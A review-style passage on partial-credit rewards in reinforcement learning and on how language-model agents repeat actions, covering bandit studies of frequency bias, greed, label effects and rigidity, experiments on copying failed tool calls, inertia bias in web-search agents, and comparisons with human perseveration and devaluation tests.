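Partial credit can overcome this limit. When Clay and colleagues also rewarded near matches, Qwen3-1.7B learned to write the exact quote almost 50% of the time. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single competition problem that it initially solved in 3.9% of attempts. Rewarding only the correct final answer raised this rate to 10.2%, while rewarding each valid step raised it to 92.2%.

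However, partial credit can also trap a model in a common but mediocre behaviour. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed a simple policy in which strengthening one answer has no direct effect on the scores of the others. On average, the logit of an answer y grows at the rate

π(y) × (r(y) − average reward)

Suppose a model gives a partly correct answer 30% of the time and a fully correct one 1% of the time. If the partly correct answer gets a reward of 0.6, the fully correct one gets 1, and everything else gets 0, the average reward is 0.19. The logit of the partly correct answer then grows at a rate of 0.123, while that of the fully correct one grows at 0.008, about 15 times more slowly. Shang and colleagues proved that a mediocre answer can delay learning in this way for an arbitrarily long time. Giving the mediocre answer no reward can speed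 up learning, even though this understates the answer's quality.

The two results are compatible. In a real language model, strengthening a partly correct argument can also make the complete argument more likely, because the two share many steps. Clay and colleagues also made the reward grow exponentially with each further step, so an incomplete solution earned much less than a complete one. In the example above, cutting the reward for the partly correct answer from 0.6 to 0.1 would make it grow about twice as fast as the fully correct answer, instead of 15 times as fast.

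## Language-model agents that repeat actions in their context

A language model can develop a tendency to repeat an action even though its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed. When the model works as an agent, a surrounding program adds each action and its result to a transcript, which becomes the model's input for the next action. Each addition can therefore change which action the model favours.

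*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) cites two earlier findings that may explain why a longer transcript often favours repetition. Parts of a language model called induction heads find earlier text that matches the current text and copy what came next. Models also become more likely to write a sentence the more often it appears in the context. The transcript therefore plays a similar role to the habit strength H in the earlier models, because it records how often the agent has taken each action. Clearing the transcript erases this record at once but does not remove behaviour that training has strengthened in the weights.

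Repeating actions from its context does not obviously make a language-model agent more efficient. A copied policy can replace a planner's search, but a language model runs the same network for every token, whether or not it is copying.

### Frequency bias in Gemma2

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured frequency bias in Google's Gemma2 models. The task had ten coloured buttons, each with its own average reward. To build a history, the researchers pressed between 2 and 10 buttons at random and then repeated the last press up to 100 times. They then measured the probability the model assigned to pressing each button next. They used five different repeated buttons and five histories for each, which required 25,000 measurements per model.

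The researchers sorted choices into three groups. The "frequent" button was the one that appeared most often in the history, the "greedy" button was the one with the best reward so far, and the rest were "other". A button that was both frequent and greedy counted as greedy, so an agent that made a "frequent" choice had passed over a button that had given a better reward.

The 2-billion-parameter model chose the frequent button 96% of the time, and its choices became more certain as the repetitions increased. The 27-billion-parameter model chose the frequent button only 14% of the time and mostly chose the greedy button, and its choices became less certain with more repetitions.

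The repeated button was also always the most recent one, so this experiment cannot separate the effect of frequency from that of recency. The researchers scored the buttons directly, which presumably left the model no chance to reason in writing first. Elsewhere in the study, over 50 turns with ten buttons, step-by-step reasoning raised the share of buttons tried from about 25% to 40% for the 2-billion-parameter model and to 65% for the 27-billion-parameter model.

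Schmied and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from pre-training, in which a model learns to predict existing text. They tried to counteract it by training the 2-billion-parameter model with rewards from similar button tasks. When the history contained at most ten repetitions, the share of frequent choices fell from 70% to 35%, while the share of "other" choices, which were neither frequent nor the best so far, rose from 8% to 35%. Greedy choices must therefore have risen only from 22% to 30%. The larger rise, in "other" choices, is useful only if the model needs to explore. With many repetitions, the model still chose the frequent button too often.

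Gemma2 dates from 2024, and even its largest version is small by current standards. The bias shrank so much between 2 and 27 billion parameters that the 96% figure is a poor guide to larger models.

### Greed and appealing labels

An agent that always takes the best action it has tried so far will also repeat itself, but because of reward. Researchers asked the 27-billion-parameter Gemma2 model to follow UCB, a standard method that adds a bonus to the value of rarely tried options. The model correctly worked out which button to press 87% of the time, but it usually pressed the best button it had already tried. When the researchers made it try every button once at the start, it performed almost as well as UCB. The model seems to have been able to use what it had seen but to have explored too little.

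Training with reward can make this greed worse. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on tasks with five options. The trained agents did better on average, but were more likely than the original models to stop exploring too early and miss the best option. Their input gave only the number of tries and the average reward for each option, not a list of past choices, so greed is a more likely explanation than copying.

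An action's name can also make a model keep choosing it. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave models a task with three options and sometimes labelled the worst one "Highest" and the best one "Lowest". The scores below come from a farming version of the task and range from 0 (always choosing the best option) to 1 (always choosing the worst).

| Model | Helpful labels | Random strings | Misleading labels |
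|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

UCB, which does not use labels, scored 0.15. The two open models often kept choosing a bad option that had a good name, while Gemini was hardly affected in this version. Each score is an average of only ten runs, but the largest differences are too big to be noise. The models also explored much more when all the rewards were negative, even though the ranking of the options was unchanged. In an experiment that uses meaningful labels or only positive rewards, other biases may therefore look like a tendency to repeat actions.

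### Rigid choice between equal options

In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) gave DeepSeek, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.1 a choice between two planets, X and Y, each with a 25% chance of yielding gold on every visit. The models made 100 choices per run, with 200 runs for each combination of model and randomness setting. The table shows results for the least random setting.

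| | DeepSeek | Gemini 2.5 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in which one planet received at least 80% of choices | 97% | 95% | 90% |
| Chance of switching after finding nothing | 3% | 3% | 9% |

People in an earlier study split their choices between two planets 49% to 51%, with a spread of 18 percentage points. DeepSeek also averaged 50% in one setting, but with a spread of 45 points, because most runs stayed with a single planet. More randomness reduced this repetition only a little, and in the most random setting DeepSeek still stayed with its choice after about 85% of failures.

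This rigidity did not reduce the models' rewards, because the two planets were equally rewarding. When Wang and colleagues raised one planet's chance of gold to 75%, all three models chose it at least 95% of the time in the least random setting. Rigidity would reduce rewards if the better planet changed, but the experiment did not test this.

The models almost always began with planet X, which the prompt named first. This could reflect a preference for the first position or for the letter X. Their later choices could be due to either repetition or greedily choosing the planet with the higher estimated value. Suppose an agent starts with a value of zero for both planets and finds gold once on X. Its value for X then stays above zero however often it fails there, while its value for the unvisited Y stays at zero. A purely greedy agent would therefore never leave X, even if it had no tendency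 to repeat its actions.

Wang and colleagues fitted a reward-driven learner to the choices, with no term for repetition. They capped the softmax constant β at 5, and the estimates came out at almost exactly this limit. If finding gold counts as a reward of 1, the value of a planet that the agent always visits averages 0.25. With the other planet at zero, the agent would stay with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−5 × 0.25)) = 78%

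The real models repeated their previous choice more than 90% of the time even after a failure, so the fitted learner switches too easily. Raising β to about 14 would make it repeat its choice 97% of the time, but so would keeping β at 5 and adding 2.2 to the score of the previous choice. The researchers acknowledge that adding a perseveration term might change their interpretation.

### A model that includes a repetition bias

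Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, published a model in October 2026 that includes such a term. In its main choice rule, the probability of an action is proportional to

exp( β × q(a) + b × R(a) )

Here q(a) is the value a planner assigns to action a, and R(a) is 1 if a was the agent's previous action and 0 otherwise. A positive b favours repetition and a negative b favours switching. The planner can look ahead to the end of the game, discounting later results, or consider only the next step. The model mixes both kinds of planning and adds a small chance of a random choice.

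The model measures payoffs in units of ten tokens, so one token counts as 0.1. If an agent cares only about its own payoff and β is 20, an action that earns one more token than another gains 20 × 0.1, or 2, in the exponent. A repetition bias of 2 toward the worse action would cancel that advantage, and a larger bias would make the agent more likely to repeat the worse action than to choose the better one.

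Abels and colleagues fitted the model to the choices of Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B in three games about shared resources. In each round, the agent chose a number from 0 to 10 while a partner followed a rule given in the prompt. The full model predicted unseen choices better than a planner that almost always took the best action. However, the main comparisons removed or fixed several parts of the model together, so they do not show whether the repetition bias was responsible for the better predictions.

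The term also depends only on the latest action. It would be the same whether the agent had taken that action once or a hundred times, whereas habit strength would differ. Each game lasted at most five rounds, so the agents had little chance to form a habit.

### Copying a call that has just failed

Agents often act by writing a line of code that calls a tool, such as a calendar or a contact list. If the call fails, most systems add the call and an error message to the transcript so that the agent can try something else. Gumaan tested whether this record makes an agent less likely to repeat the call. The study used six models that are tiny by current standards, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters.

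Gumaan made each failing call by changing a correct one, for example by leaving out a required detail, and measured how the record of the failure changed the log-probability of the model writing that call again. The record made the call more likely in all six models, by about 1.03 nats per token on average, which is equivalent to multiplying each token's probability by 2.8. Among four candidate calls, the failed call's probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

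Before seeing the failed call, none of the models would have written it as their most probable text. After seeing it, they would have repeated it exactly in 19% of cases on average, but the rate was 43% for the smallest model and zero for two of the others.

Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral note that the system had recorded the call, to separate the message's effect from that of copying. Most of the increase in the call's probability remained. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, seeing the call with the neutral note raised the call's log-probability by 9.9 nats, and marking it as failed added another 4.0. The error message may have made the call easier to copy by repeating the tool's name and the call's details. In a second task, where models repaired short programs, error messages made the failed program slightly less likely, but copying had a much larger effect.

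Models were also about as likely to repeat a call when its failure message was changed to a success message. This resembles repetition learning, but it is not a clean test because an agent has no reason to repeat a call that has already succeeded.

Other changes to the transcript also point to copying:

- A longer error message that explained the correct format had no measurable effect, and nor did an instruction not to repeat failed calls.
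- Quoting the failed call inside the error message made a repeat 0.7 nats more likely.
- A second failure of the same call added 3.3 nats and a third added another 0.7, so each repetition added less than the one before, as it does to H.
- Replacing the call with a short description of what went wrong made a repeat 13.2 nats less likely.

### What reduced repeated failures

Gumaan then let Qwen2.5-0.5B carry out 24 simulated office tasks on its own, with up to six steps per task. The model always generated its most probable text. In the standard setup, 31% of its failed actions exactly repeated an action that had already failed in the same task.

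| Treatment of failed actions | Tasks solved | Failed actions that were exact repeats | Runs that ended in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call and error message kept | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Instruction not to repeat added | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Call replaced by a description | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Failed step deleted | 33% | 80% | 67% |
| Call kept, but exact repeats blocked | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Description used and exact repeats blocked | 33% | 7% | 4% |

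Blocking exact repeats clearly reduced them, but the agent solved no more tasks. Avoiding a failed call is not enough, because a model this small may be unable to find the right one. The instruction helped the agent solve more tasks, although its effect on repetition could be due to chance. The effect of the description alone could also be due to chance.

Deleting the failed step made repetition much worse. If an agent makes the same mistake six times, five of the six failures (83%) are repeats, so a rate of 80% is close to the maximum. With the failed step deleted, the agent saw the same text as before, and since it always wrote its most probable answer, it made the same call again. These repeats cannot come from a habit formed during the task, because the agent had no record of its earlier attempts. An observer who saw only the actions could easily mistake them for perseveration.

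A record of a failed call can help an agent abandon its own mistake, even if the wording of the call also encourages copying. In the office tasks, the failed call was the agent's own first choice, and keeping a record of it reduced exact repeats from 80% to 31%. In the probability tests, where failure records encouraged repetition, Gumaan chose the failed call, and the models would hardly ever have written it themselves.

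Within each family of models, the larger ones copied failed calls less. A line fitted to all six models suggests that the effect would disappear at about 38 billion parameters. Gumaan warns against relying on this figure, because leaving out a single model can change it to anywhere from 20 to 79 billion.

### Judging a search as one's own

Larger models can also stick with an earlier decision when they no longer should. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this inertia bias in *From Inertia to Objectivity* and tested it in agents that research questions on the web. Given a list of search results, the agent had to decide whether to open a page or search again. The transcript showed the search as the model's own in one condition and presented the same results as outside information in the other.

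Three people independently judged what the agent should do next, and the researchers kept only the cases where all three agreed. In 245 of these cases, the search results were irrelevant, so the agent should have searched again. In the other 209, at least one result looked useful, so it should have opened a page. The table shows how often each model chose correctly.

| Model | Irrelevant results, own search | Irrelevant results, outside information | Useful results, own search | Useful results, outside information |
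|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66% | 87% | 98% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 68% | 82% | 95% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31% | 62% | 98% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | 59% | 98% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 25% | 100% | 92% |
| Qwen3-max | 26% | 41% | 98% | 97% |

Every model was worse at rejecting irrelevant results but better at accepting useful ones when the search was its own. The main change seems to be that the models were more likely to open pages, whatever the results.

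The standard measure d′ captures how well a model tells useful results from irrelevant ones, separately from this willingness. Assuming every wrong answer was the other of the two actions, d′ for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is about 2.4 for both its own searches and outside information, so it judged both equally well. For GPT-4.1, d′ is 1.2 for its own searches and 1.3 for outside information. Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at judging its own searches, with a d′ of 1.6 compared with 2.1 for outside information.

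Inertia bias is different from frequency bias. The only action in the transcript was a search, so a model that copied its most frequent action would have searched again, which was the right response because the results were irrelevant. The models more often opened a page instead. They may have been persisting with their earlier search, or they may have learned in training that opening a page usually follows a search. Such a learned pattern would resemble the action sequences proposed by Dezfouli and Balleine.

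The two conditions also differed in format, because only one contained a tool call. Showing the model another agent's search in the same format would test whether ownership matters. Zhang and colleagues did rule out a simpler explanation, finding that 18 surface features of the search results, such as snippet length, could not predict when a model would change its answer between conditions.

An 8-billion-parameter model trained to make better decisions at this step rejected irrelevant results 67% of the time after its own search and 69% when the results came from outside, so training may be able to remove most of the gap. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the newest general model in the test, still had a gap of 14 percentage points. None of the studies in this section tested the strongest models of late 2026, so it is unclear how much of this behaviour remains in those models.

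### Comparison with human perseveration

The smallest Gemma2 model's frequency bias meets the basic definition of perseveration, because the model repeated an action that its rewards did not justify. It kept choosing the frequent button even though a better one was in plain view. The bias was also much stronger than the small effect that Nebe and colleagues found in people, which would rarely outweigh a clear difference in reward.

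The causes are probably different too. A person who repeats a mistake under a heavy memory load, as in Collins's experiments, may no longer remember that it was a mistake, whereas Gumaan's agents had both the failed call and the error message in their context. Their tendency to repeat also depended heavily on the exact wording of the call, since replacing the call with a description of the same failure removed most of the tendency. No similar effect is known in human habits, which attach to movements and situations.

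Human habits can also outlast the situation in which they formed, whereas a model's tendency to copy from its transcript ends when someone deletes the transcript, unless the behaviour is also in its weights. This makes the tendency easier to correct than a human habit, although Gumaan's results show that deleting the wrong part of the transcript can make repetition worse.

The resemblance is weaker for the other behaviours. Choosing rigidly between equal planets looks like perseveration, but greed could explain it equally well. Inertia bias concerns what an agent does after an action, not whether it repeats that action.

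### What a devaluation test would require

None of these seven studies is a devaluation test. In the Gemma2 experiment, the frequent button gave less reward than another button from the start, so the researchers never made a wanted outcome unwanted. Gumaan's agents observed their own action fail, which is more like a lever ceasing to deliver food than like the food becoming unpleasant. Wang and colleagues did not change what either planet offered during a run.

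A test for habit formation could give a language model a transcript in which a red button delivers apples and a blue one delivers pears, both worth one point. One version would contain five presses of the red button and another a hundred, with the same number of blue presses in each. A new message would then reduce the value of apples to zero, without mentioning the buttons, and the model would choose again without seeing any further results. If it still pressed red after a hundred repetitions but not after five, its behavior would resemble that of overtrained rats, which keep pressing a lever after the food it delivers has lost its value.

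The experimenter would need to swap the colours and their order between runs, and in some runs replace the list of presses with a summary. If the preference for red disappeared in the runs with a summary, the model was probably copying text. The experimenter should also ask the model which fruit each button delivers, to rule out confusion.
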